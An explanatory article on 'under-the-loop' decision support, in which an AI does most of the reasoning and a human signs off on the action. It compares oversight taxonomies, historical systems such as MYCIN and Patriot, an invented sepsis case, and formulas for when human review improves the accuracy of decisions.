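# Under-the-loop AI decision support: when the AI does the reasoning and a human carries out the action

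## What is under-the-loop decision support?

In under-the-loop decision support, an artificial intelligence (AI) system does most of the reasoning about a case, but nothing happens until a human carries out the action. For example, a doctor signs a prescription that software drafted, a claims officer denies a claim that a model scored as unfounded, or a commander orders a strike on a target that a program picked out. In each case, the person formally makes the decision. People disagree about whether the person actually decides or only ratifies the recommendation, meaning that they carry it out without making a judgement of their own that could have changed it.

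The label "under the loop" is recent, and writers use it in conflicting ways. It follows the older terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human in the loop contributes something the system needs before it can complete a decision, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in.

### The four stages of a decision

Engineers who study automation could describe this division of labour long before the label existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A car's navigation system, for instance, gathers the car's position and traffic reports, works out travel times and picks a route, but leaves the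 steering to the driver.

Under-the-loop systems roughly fit that profile. The AI performs the first two stages and most of the third. The human performs the fourth and the rest of the third, which is usually a choice between accepting the option on the screen and doing something else. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a doctor who used to examine a patient, weigh the findings and choose a drug now examines a recommendation instead.

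*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes much the same split using the OODA loop, which models decision-making as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The AI observes and orients, and may do part of the deciding. The human is mainly a "safety checkpoint" who makes the final decision and acts on it. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the human often has little or no awareness of the situation when the recommendation arrives, because they took no part in the first two steps.

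Their experiment gives this some support. Online volunteers played a Mars mission commander who had to approve or abort a probe's landing with advice from an AI. Some first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, while a control group went straight to the charts of the proposed trajectory. The volunteers who had seen the conditions made better judgments both before and after seeing the AI's advice, and they were better at identifying where the AI tended to fail. But they were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, so the result is weak evidence about doctors working in their own departments.

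### An invented case

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at night with a fever and a fast pulse. The department's AI reads her vital signs, laboratory results and typed notes. It flags sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which delay can kill, and recommends an antibiotic. A doctor with eleven other patients sees two lines on a screen, "Sepsis likely" and "Give piperacillin-tazobactam, 4.5 grams, intravenously." The doctor signs the order, and a nurse gives the drug. Piperacillin is a penicillin, and years ago this patient had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin. The AI did not read the only record of that reaction, a letter from another hospital that a clerk had scanned into her file as an image.

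In the first stage, while the AI is acquiring information, the doctor knows almost nothing about what it has read, because the screen does not list its sources. She could open the patient's documents and find the letter, if she had a reason to look. She could also walk to the bedside and ask the patient whether any medicine has ever made her ill. That would take perhaps ten seconds and is the easiest check in this example.

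At the analysis stage, the AI judges that sepsis is likely from a temperature of 38.9 degrees, a pulse of 118, low blood pressure and a raised lactate level. The doctor knows this conclusion, and a careful doctor might well check the inputs, which are all on the chart. Checking them would not help, because the AI is right about the sepsis, and confirming this would make her more confident in a recommendation that is about to injure the patient.

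Then the AI selects a drug. It matches the likely source of infection to an antibiotic and checks the choice against the allergy field in the record, which is empty. The drug and dose look ordinary to the doctor, and she might have chosen them herself for a patient without the allergy. An empty field looks the same on the screen whether somebody asked and the patient had no allergies or nobody asked, but the doctor could check which happened.

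People carry out the last stage. The doctor signs the recommendation, turning it into an order. This makes her the executor, the person who takes the final action and holds formal authority over it. The nurse compares the order with the patient's wristband and the same empty allergy field, and finds no conflict. The nurse could also have asked the patient. Both the doctor and the nurse have looked at something before acting, and neither has broken an obvious rule.

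A doctor working without the AI could have missed the letter just as easily. But she would have had to take a history to reach a diagnosis, and doctors routinely ask about allergies when they take one. With the AI making the diagnosis, she no longer takes a history, so that safeguard is gone. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, may also have contributed to the accident. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that this bias leads people both to miss things and to act wrongly when the aid is imperfect. But a doctor without the bias, who checked the diagnosis carefully, could have signed the same order.

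In *Beyond Recommendations*, a study of decision aids for airline pilots, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) criticize what they call "recommendation-centric" support, in which the system goes straight from its input data to a suggested end result. They argue that this pushes people to reason backward, from the recommendation to the data that might justify it, when they would otherwise start from the situation and work towards a choice. One of their examples is a real sepsis tool that computes a risk score and sends an alert above a threshold. They describe it as helping only with the final stage of the decision, whereas in the four-stage account such a tool does nearly everything except that stage. The two descriptions are compatible because the tool does the early stages itself without helping the doctor do them.

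### Three conditions

As a working definition, an arrangement counts as under-the-loop decision support when it meets three conditions:

1. The AI's recommendation settles most cases.
2. Nothing happens without a human's act.
3. That human holds the formal authority over the act, and so may refuse.

A recommendation here is any output that states or clearly implies what to do in a particular case. For example, a sepsis score that turns red above a threshold is a recommendation if everyone on the ward understands red to mean that the patient should get antibiotics.

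The first condition is the hardest to verify. "Settles" means that if the AI had recommended something else, the executor would usually have done something else. Agreement between doctor and AI doesn't establish this, because two competent judges will agree on most easy cases without influencing each other. The condition depends on how people use the system, so it can't be checked by inspecting the software alone. The same sepsis program could be under-the-loop support in a crowded emergency department and a second opinion on a quiet ward where doctors examine every patient before they open the program. The second and third conditions are easier to verify because they depend on how the software connects to the world and who has the right to sign.

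Each condition excludes some systems. A search tool that finds the hospital's guideline on sepsis fails the first, because the doctor still has to decide whether the patient has sepsis and what to do about it. An insulin pump that measures blood sugar and adjusts the dose by itself fails the second. A warehouse system that dictates the order in which a worker collects items fails the third, because the worker has to follow that order whether or not he or she agrees with it.

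Some systems that use sophisticated AI also fall outside this definition. Zhang and colleagues built one for pilots who may have to divert to another airport. One version doesn't recommend an airport. Throughout the normal flight, it marks possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, so that the pilots already know their surroundings if an emergency comes. Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool that directs pathologists to regions of a tissue image that might contain tumour, without revealing how the model classified them. In both cases, the AI acquires much of the information and does some of the analysis, but the human still has to reach the conclusion.

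### The advisory programs of the 1970s

Doctors tested computer advice early, and the first programs divided the four stages differently. In 1971 a team at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, examined the patient and recorded the findings. The team entered them into the computer, which calculated a probability for each of a short list of diseases. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the program's top diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of 304 patients, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician who saw each case.

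The team withheld the program's output from the clinicians during the trial, so the figures compare the program with unaided judgement. Had the surgeons followed the program in choosing between appendicitis and pain with no apparent cause, they would have performed six needless operations. They actually performed more than twenty, and they also kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours before deciding to operate. On these figures, the surgeons would have done better to follow the program than to rely on their own judgement. de Dombal and colleagues drew a milder conclusion, denying that they had built a system of "computer diagnosis" and saying that the program could help a clinician reach his own diagnosis.

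A follow-up study, *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975), found that when new staff used a simplified version of the system, the accuracy of the clinicians' own unaided diagnoses rose from 73% to 84% over five months. It fell back towards the old level after the team withdrew the computer's feedback, so the doctors' judgement seems to have improved only while they had the system. The approach later spread, and *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) studied it in eight centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients.

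MYCIN, which a group at Stanford developed in the same decade, went further by choosing the treatment. It advised on antibiotics for serious infections by chaining together several hundred if-then rules. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 1978 session about a real patient with suspected meningitis, though the program was not used to treat him. The user answers 43 numbered questions, entering the patient's age, cultures and spinal fluid counts. When the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the user types WHY, and the program prints the rule that would use the answer. Typing HOW shows the grounds for an earlier conclusion.

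MYCIN names ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses, only after question 41, which is whether the patient has a significant allergic reaction to any antimicrobial drug. The user had to answer that question because the program had no other way to get the information. Nobody has to answer it in the invented sepsis case.

MYCIN's advice compared well with that of human specialists when it was tested. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program and to nine human prescribers or prescribing teams. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty specialists. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is very few. The test also measured only analysis and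 selection, not the gathering of information, because the program worked from case summaries that people had already compiled.

Accuracy and explanations were not enough to bring such programs into general use. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed the role that the early designers, themselves included, had given the physician. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician hands over the case and waits for an answer. Their own program, INTERNIST-1, covered all of general internal medicine and worked this way. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, during which the user translated the case into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, typed it in and watched the program work. The team came to see that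 few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, and that the oracle model made no use of the ability they still had.

Its successor, QMR, was a set of tools that answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A physician could enter a few puzzling findings and get a list of diseases that fit them. She could also propose a diagnosis, and the program would list the findings it explained, the expected findings that were missing, and what to look for next. In this second use, the physician reasoned first and the program criticised her diagnosis, which is nearly the reverse of the sepsis case. Miller (1994), in his review *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, reported that diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become common, although no single one was in widespread use.

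An AI that reads the electronic record fixes one of the oracle's two defects. It spares the doctor the hour of typing, which was the more obvious reason not to use INTERNIST-1. The doctor still hands the reasoning over to the AI, and this is now quick enough to do for every patient. Typing in the findings had at least forced somebody to go through them one by one before seeing an answer.

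## How does it differ from a human in or on the loop?

The "loop" is a control system's cycle of observing, deciding what to do, acting, and observing again. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) describe three positions a person can have relative to this loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only with a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person receives status updates and gives it guidance. With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. Hobbs and Li think approval suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to evaluate each proposal. They put the human on the loop when people can't decide fast enough.

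### Patriot's two modes

The American Patriot air defence system can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In each, the radar detects and classifies an object. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The practical difference is that if the operator does nothing, the system fires only in automatic mode. In a talk, Singh and Szajnfarber (2023), systems engineers at George Washington University, used semi-automatic mode as their standard example of a human in the loop and automatic mode as their standard example of a human on the loop.

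During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, first a British Tornado and later a US Navy F-18. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the units in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. Because the units were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile's seeker found the F-18. The launch had required a human act, but the director had intended only to prepare the launchers.

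Hawley concludes more broadly that automation in the hands of a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch similarly counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop.

### The four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who reasons about the case | Whose act is necessary | Who implements | If the human does nothing |
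|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Human, machine or both | The human's, usually with the machine's | Usually the machine | Nothing happens |
| Human on the loop | Mostly the machine | The machine's | The machine | The action goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | The machine | The machine's | The machine | The action goes ahead |
| Under-the-loop decision support | Mostly the AI | The human's | The human, or staff on the human's order | Nothing happens |

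The first and last rows are nearly the same. The column on who implements doesn't separate them cleanly, because a claims officer who presses "deny" may leave the software to write and send the letter. Under-the-loop support is distinct mainly in who reasons, which the term "in the loop" doesn't specify. That term covers both a commander who studies the radar picture for ten minutes and an operator who presses the button whenever a light comes on. Under-the-loop support is therefore best understood as a special case of the human in the loop, in which the AI has done most of the thinking by the time the human acts.

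### An unsettled label

Not everyone uses the word "under" this way. The most systematic scheme is Singh and Szajnfarber's. In *Preposition Salad* (2025), they complained that inconsistent use of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" leaves it unclear what kind of oversight or collaboration people intend. They set out their own vocabulary there and in a later journal article, *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight* (2025), and present it as a decision tree in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025).

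They begin by asking whose action is strictly necessary for the loop to be complete. If the human and the AI must both act, the human is in the loop. This covers teams that share the work, and also a human who approves a single plan or selects from several. If only one party's action is necessary, that party is the primary actor, and they ask whose initiative brings in the other. An AI that steps in unasked is overseeing the human, while an AI that acts only when the human directs it is assisting. Finally, they ask whether the secondary party has direct access to the controls or only indirect access. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* (2026), gives warnings as an example of indirect oversight, and collecting and providing information as an example of indirect assistance. The answers produce eight labels:

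| Primary actor | Other party steps in unasked, direct access | Steps in unasked, indirect access | Acts on request, direct access | Acts on request, indirect access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | AI-on-the-loop | AI-over-the-loop | AI-along-the-loop | AI-under-the-loop |
| AI | Human-on-the-loop | Human-over-the-loop | Human-along-the-loop | Human-under-the-loop |

Cars illustrate the top row. Emergency braking activates automatically and controls the brakes. A lane departure warning also activates automatically, but only alerts the driver. Adaptive cruise control directly controls the car's speed, but only after the driver turns it on. A navigation system that reports the traffic ahead when the driver asks would be AI-under-the-loop.

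The invented sepsis program does not belong in that last category. It flagged the patient without the doctor asking, and it could not give the patient any treatment itself. If the doctor is the primary actor, the program is AI-over-the-loop, like the lane departure warning. If the program's recommendation is a necessary part of the process, the doctor is a human approver, and so in the loop. The program would be AI-under-the-loop only if the doctor had to ask for help first, so Singh and Szajnfarber's term better fits the guideline search tool that the working definition excludes. "Human-under-the-loop" fits no better, because there the AI acts and the human supplies information when the AI requests it.

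Usage has also shifted. In their 2023 talk, Singh and Szajnfarber seem to have applied "AI-under-the-loop" more widely, to systems where the AI takes the role usually given to a human on the loop. In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) credit the taxonomy to Singh and Szajnfarber but describe human-under-the-loop as an arrangement in which AI controls or influences human behaviour. That description is hard to reconcile with the decision tree. It is closer to the doctor's situation, but it would also cover the warehouse worker who has to follow the machine's instructions.

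There is some evidence that these distinctions affect results. Singh and Szajnfarber simulated an unmanned vehicle crossing mined roads, with a human and an AI dividing the work of judging roads and choosing routes. Changing how the two worked together significantly changed travel time and the number of mines hit, even when the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The mixed systems' results did not simply fall between those of the human-only and AI-only versions. But the humans were simulated too, so the results depend on assumptions about how people behave. For example, the simulated approver trusted the AI a little more after each correct decision and much less after the vehicle hit a mine. The findings are a reason to test these arrangements with real people, but they can't replace those tests.

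### Gate or switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) want to replace the spatial picture with a causal one. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce any output without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces an output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it. They call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch.

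The difference is easy to miss on older scales of automation. In the paper that set out the four stages, Parasuraman and colleagues also rank levels of machine authority. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these two levels, even though they are adjacent on the scale. Switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode changes the human's role in the same way.

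By this test the sepsis doctor is a gate, since nobody gives the antibiotic until she signs. Baum and Laux say that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop "however routine" it is. But suppose she would have signed just as readily for a different antibiotic if the AI had recommended it. Then her signature was necessary for the patient to get a drug, but it had no influence on which one.

Their account allows the doctor in the sepsis case to be constitutive in form but only corrective in effect, because they accept that a person's role depends on which process one is describing. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but reroutes itself around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Similarly, the doctor is constitutive in the process of treating the patient, but her role in choosing the treatment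 is corrective, because the AI reaches an answer without her and she can override it.

Even the word "corrective" may overstate the doctor's role. Baum and Laux use the term "human overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene. The doctor had the right to refuse but little chance of knowing that she should. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared human on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in the loop.

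They also ask whether the human's judgement is independent of the machine. They call the arrangement complementary if the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means, and hybrid if not, as with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display. The sepsis doctor's case counts as complementary because she could have examined the patient and made the diagnosis herself, although she did not. The test therefore does not detect ratification, where the person could have made a judgement but did not.

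### How many real questions does the human answer?

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue from the answer. In their model, the human is the oracle. They count how many "real queries" the program makes, meaning questions where different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The human can always reply "stop", but stopping the program with no output does not make a query real. This gives three main types:

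- **Trivial monitoring:** The program makes no real queries. The human can let it finish or stop it, and cannot otherwise change the result. Mathematically, the machine computes a function that does not depend on the human.
- **Endpoint action:** The program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer becomes the output. This is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
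- **Involved interaction:** The program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and keeps computing between answers. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. If it offers one route for the driver to accept or reject, the driver is trivially monitoring it. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver and the planner would work through where to go, when to leave and how many stops to make, with each answer affecting what the planner does next.

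The sepsis doctor's classification depends on what the screen lets her do. If she can only sign or dismiss the order, she is trivially monitoring the program, even though nothing happens without her. If she can replace the drug before signing, she is performing an endpoint action. MYCIN, the 1970s antibiotic program, would count as an involved interaction, because the user answered dozens of questions and many of the answers could change the prescription.

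Chiodo and colleagues treat trivial monitoring as a form of human on the loop. So a doctor with only "sign" and "dismiss" buttons is on the loop in their scheme but in the loop in Baum and Laux's. The schemes differ because Baum and Laux ask whether there would be any output without her, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether she could change the output. The second question is more revealing for under-the-loop support because it identifies cases where the doctor can block a recommendation but can't improve it.

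It still isn't enough, because it concerns the answers a human could give, and people may not use the freedom they have. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a legal case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which a human made the final decision but the court treated the arrangement much like trivial monitoring. They suggest that a more involved interaction could have broken the automation bias that reduced the human's role in this way. They also warn that a long series of small exchanges can hide superficial engagement. Human limits matter too. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to choosing from a list of about a million options, but only the questions are practical for a person.

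### Who is in charge?

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop. In a true human-in-the-loop system, they say, the AI drives the decision and people supply labels, corrections or advice, as when a video recommender takes account of users' feedback. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a human controls the process and the AI supports it. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and the AI suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician can answer that relieving acute pain matters more, or can change the prescription if the patient never mentioned the diabetes.

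That physician had already made a decision when the AI gave its output. The sepsis doctor had not, so she fits only half of the description. She holds the final authority, and the hospital would still treat sepsis without the AI, which is one of the signs of AI-in-the-loop that Natarajan and colleagues give. But they also say that the AI "drives" inference in human-in-the-loop systems, as it did in her case. Their examples show how small the difference can be. When a physician chooses and tailors a treatment plan from AI-generated candidates, they classify it as collaboration with the human in charge. When humans confirm transactions that an AI has flagged as possible fraud, they classify it as automation, even though a human makes the final decision in both cases.

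*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adopts the AI-in-the-loop label and associates it with final human authority and continuous human involvement. In the sepsis case, the doctor has final authority but is involved only for about as long as it takes to read two lines.

Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the two types are often nested. Checking for drug interactions is a narrow task that suits automation, but it is part of the wider task of medical diagnosis, which does not. They insist on the distinction mainly because the two types need different evaluations. Measuring the AI's accuracy makes sense when the AI is in charge, but when the human is in charge, evaluators need to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the AI. An under-the-loop system needs both measurements, because doctors often act on the AI's errors but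 may also reject correct advice.

### Does it need a name of its own?

A sceptic could say that this is a human in the loop done badly. The doctor was supposed to exercise judgement, but she didn't have the time or the information to do it. On this view, the hospital needs more staff and a better screen, and the term "under the loop" adds nothing useful. Baum and Laux's definitions partly support the sceptic, since they already classify the doctor as in the loop.

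One problem with this objection is that ratifying is not always bad. In the Leeds trial, following the program would have spared some patients a needless operation. A hospital might reasonably let an accurate program settle most cases of a certain kind and have a doctor sign. Calling this a failed version of something else assumes that the goal was the doctor's independent judgement, and whether it should have been depends on how good that judgement is.

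"In the loop" is also too broad a term to help diagnose what went wrong. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists use it both for people who label training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. It is therefore worth having a separate name for the case where the AI reasons and the human acts, but "under the loop" may be a poor choice because Singh and Szajnfarber already use it for something else.

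Other critics object to the concept of the loop itself. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop using it to evaluate AI, because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop of driving the car and on the loop of managing its speed. The concept also sets no minimum standard for the human's contribution. It draws attention away from the people who shaped the system earlier and encourages policymakers to put a human at the end and consider the problem solved. DiNapoli would instead ask how humans keep control of the process and how much control they keep.

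In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that most decision systems contain no loop. In a robot, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the motors. A decision system collects information from many places, but its outcome does not routinely return to them. They think people confuse a control loop like the robot's with being "kept in the loop" by a colleague, which means only receiving information. The confusion lets companies present a system as safe because a human is somewhere nearby, much as greenwashing presents a product as good for the environment. The argument about missing loops is a little too strong for medicine, where staff measure a patient's temperature and pulse again after treatment and the AI can read the new values. It is more convincing for a denied insurance claim, where the model may never receive information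 about whether the denial was correct.

The best reply to these critics is to keep the loop but specify which task it belongs to. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) does this by starting with a technician who regulates the temperature of an industrial oven, supposing that a machine runs the same loop, and comparing how each carries out every function in it. This avoids treating the human as a fixed checkpoint. In the sepsis case, it would mean recording who gathered the findings, who chose the drug and who gave it. That would answer DiNapoli's worry about where to draw the loop in each case, but not his point about minimum standards.

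Replacing the loop terms with a scale of autonomy would not solve the problem. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks AI agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. By that measure, the sepsis program has little autonomy, even though it made the diagnosis and chose the drug.

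## When does the human's review improve the decision?

To tell whether the sepsis doctor judged the case or only approved the recommendation, we would need to know what she would have done with different advice. Nobody can observe that in a single case, but researchers can estimate it over many cases, either by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice or by comparing people who get advice with people who don't. Whether the review improved the decisions is a separate question, because a person can judge every case conscientiously and still make the results worse.

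### What an agreement rate can show

The easiest thing to measure is how often people follow the AI, but we can't conclude much from a high rate without knowing how often they would have agreed with it anyway. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for sepsis. The AI is right in 90% of cases, and the doctor working without it is right in 85%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 76.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.85) and both are wrong in 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15). Because there are only two options, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree in 78% of cases.

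The doctor's and the AI's errors probably aren't independent, since some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. At the extreme, the doctor is wrong about every patient the AI is wrong about. They then agree on those 10% of patients and on the 85% whom the doctor gets right, so unaided agreement can't exceed 95%. If the hospital finds that its doctors follow the AI in 97% of cases, the advice must have changed their answer in at least 2% of cases, and in at least 19% if the errors are independent.

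The doctors' final answers differ from the AI's in only 3% of cases, so their accuracy is now between 87% and 93%, which is better than the 85% they managed alone. This doesn't show that the changes did any harm. The doctors also didn't necessarily approve the AI's answers without checking them, since they may have checked its reasons and found them convincing. The calculation also requires the doctors' unaided accuracy on the same patients, and a hospital that has used the AI for years may have no way to measure it.

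### Comparing answers before and after advice

A more direct method is to ask for an answer, show the recommendation, and ask again. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (recommendation − initial)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, the AI puts it at 70%, and she settles on 60%. She moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, and it is undefined if she and the AI started with the same number.

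Someone who ratifies will have a weight of 1 in case after case, but so will someone who has good reason to think the AI is much more accurate than they are. The formula measures how far people moved, but it can't measure whether they should have moved that far because it doesn't include the right answer.

For choices between options, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that take the right answer into account. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance is how often the person ends up right when their first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person stays right when their first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong. Someone who accepts every recommendation scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who ignores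 all advice scores the reverse. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 physicians who work with skin diseases. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

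| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer was right | 473 decisions, of which 467 ended right | 48 decisions, of which 31 ended right |
| Physician's first answer was wrong | 171 decisions, of which 110 ended right | 44 decisions, of which none ended right |

Relative AI reliance was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and relative self-reliance was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%, so the physicians were not simply approving CORA's answers. But their resistance to wrong advice depended heavily on how they judged the citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the experimenters did not control the physicians' opinions of the citations. The study also had no group that got a second chance to answer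 without CORA's advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

### When review beats the recommendation

Four quantities determine how accurate the decisions are after a human has reviewed them:

- *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right.
- *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the person overrides.
- *r* is the share of those overrides that reach the right answer.
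- *f* is the share of the AI's right recommendations that the person overrides.

The final decision is right if the AI was right and the person left the recommendation alone, or if the AI was wrong and the person both overrode it and chose correctly. Adding these together gives:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cr*

Suppose that *a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.40, *r* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.05. In 1,000 cases, the AI is right 900 times, and the doctor wrongly overrides 45 of those recommendations, which leaves 855 right decisions. The AI is wrong 100 times. The doctor overrides 40 of these errors and replaces 30 of them with the right answer. In total, she makes 855 + 30 = 885 right decisions, or 88.5%. That is better than the 85% she would manage alone, but worse than the 90% she would get by accepting every recommendation.

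She catches four in ten of the AI's errors and rejects one in twenty of its correct recommendations. Because she sees nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, those rejections add more errors than her corrections remove. Her review beats the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*cr* is larger than *af*, so *f* must be below (1 − *a*)*cr*/*a*, which here is about 3.3%.

A more accurate AI makes this limit much stricter. If *a* rises to 0.98 and the doctor is as good as before at catching errors, she corrects 6 of the 20 errors in 1,000 cases. Her review then lowers accuracy if she overrides more than 6 of the 980 right recommendations, or about 0.6%. If she continues to override 5% of them, she adds 49 errors, and the final accuracy is 93.7%, compared with 98% if she had signed everything.

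The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians' final answers were wrong in 67 of those 644 and right in 31 of the 92 where CORA was wrong, so they scored almost five percentage points below CORA. Yet in all but 44 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right. Physicians who always chose correctly between the two would have scored 94%.

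Other experiments suggest that catching 40% of errors is a reasonable assumption. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice given without explanations and 37.7% of wrong advice given with them. If these figures count only overrides that reached the right answer, they correspond to *cr* rather than *c*, and are somewhat better than the 30% in the example. The equivalent figure for Chanda and colleagues' physicians is 34%.

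The formula only tallies outcomes, but using it to predict results requires assuming that every case has one right answer and that the AI's accuracy is known for the cases the doctor sees, which may differ from the cases its developers tested. With only two options, *r* is always 1, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. In the sepsis case it would be lower, since a doctor who rejects one unsuitable antibiotic can choose another.

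The riskiest assumption is that *c* and *r* stay the same when the AI improves. The remaining errors may be ones that people also find hard, or people may check less carefully once errors become rare, and either would lower *c*. But some errors could also remain because the AI never receives certain information, such as the scanned allergy letter, and a doctor who talks to the patient could catch these easily. Review might then help more than the formula predicts, because the doctor would be overriding the AI based on something specific she knew about the patient.

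### When some errors cost more than others

Counting right answers treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Let *L* be the harm that a correction prevents and *K* the harm done by changing a right recommendation to a wrong one. Review then reduces total harm when (1 − *a*)*crL* is larger than *afK*, so the largest tolerable *f* is *L*/*K* times what it would be if all errors were equally bad.

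Suppose the AI makes errors like giving penicillin to an allergic patient, while the doctor's mistaken overrides only replace a good antibiotic with a slightly less suitable one. If an AI error is ten times as harmful as a mistaken override, the tolerable *f* rises from 3.3% to about 33% for the AI that is right 90% of the time, and from 0.6% to about 6% for the one that is right 98% of the time. Review by the doctor who overrides 5% of right recommendations is now worthwhile in both cases, although only narrowly in the second case.

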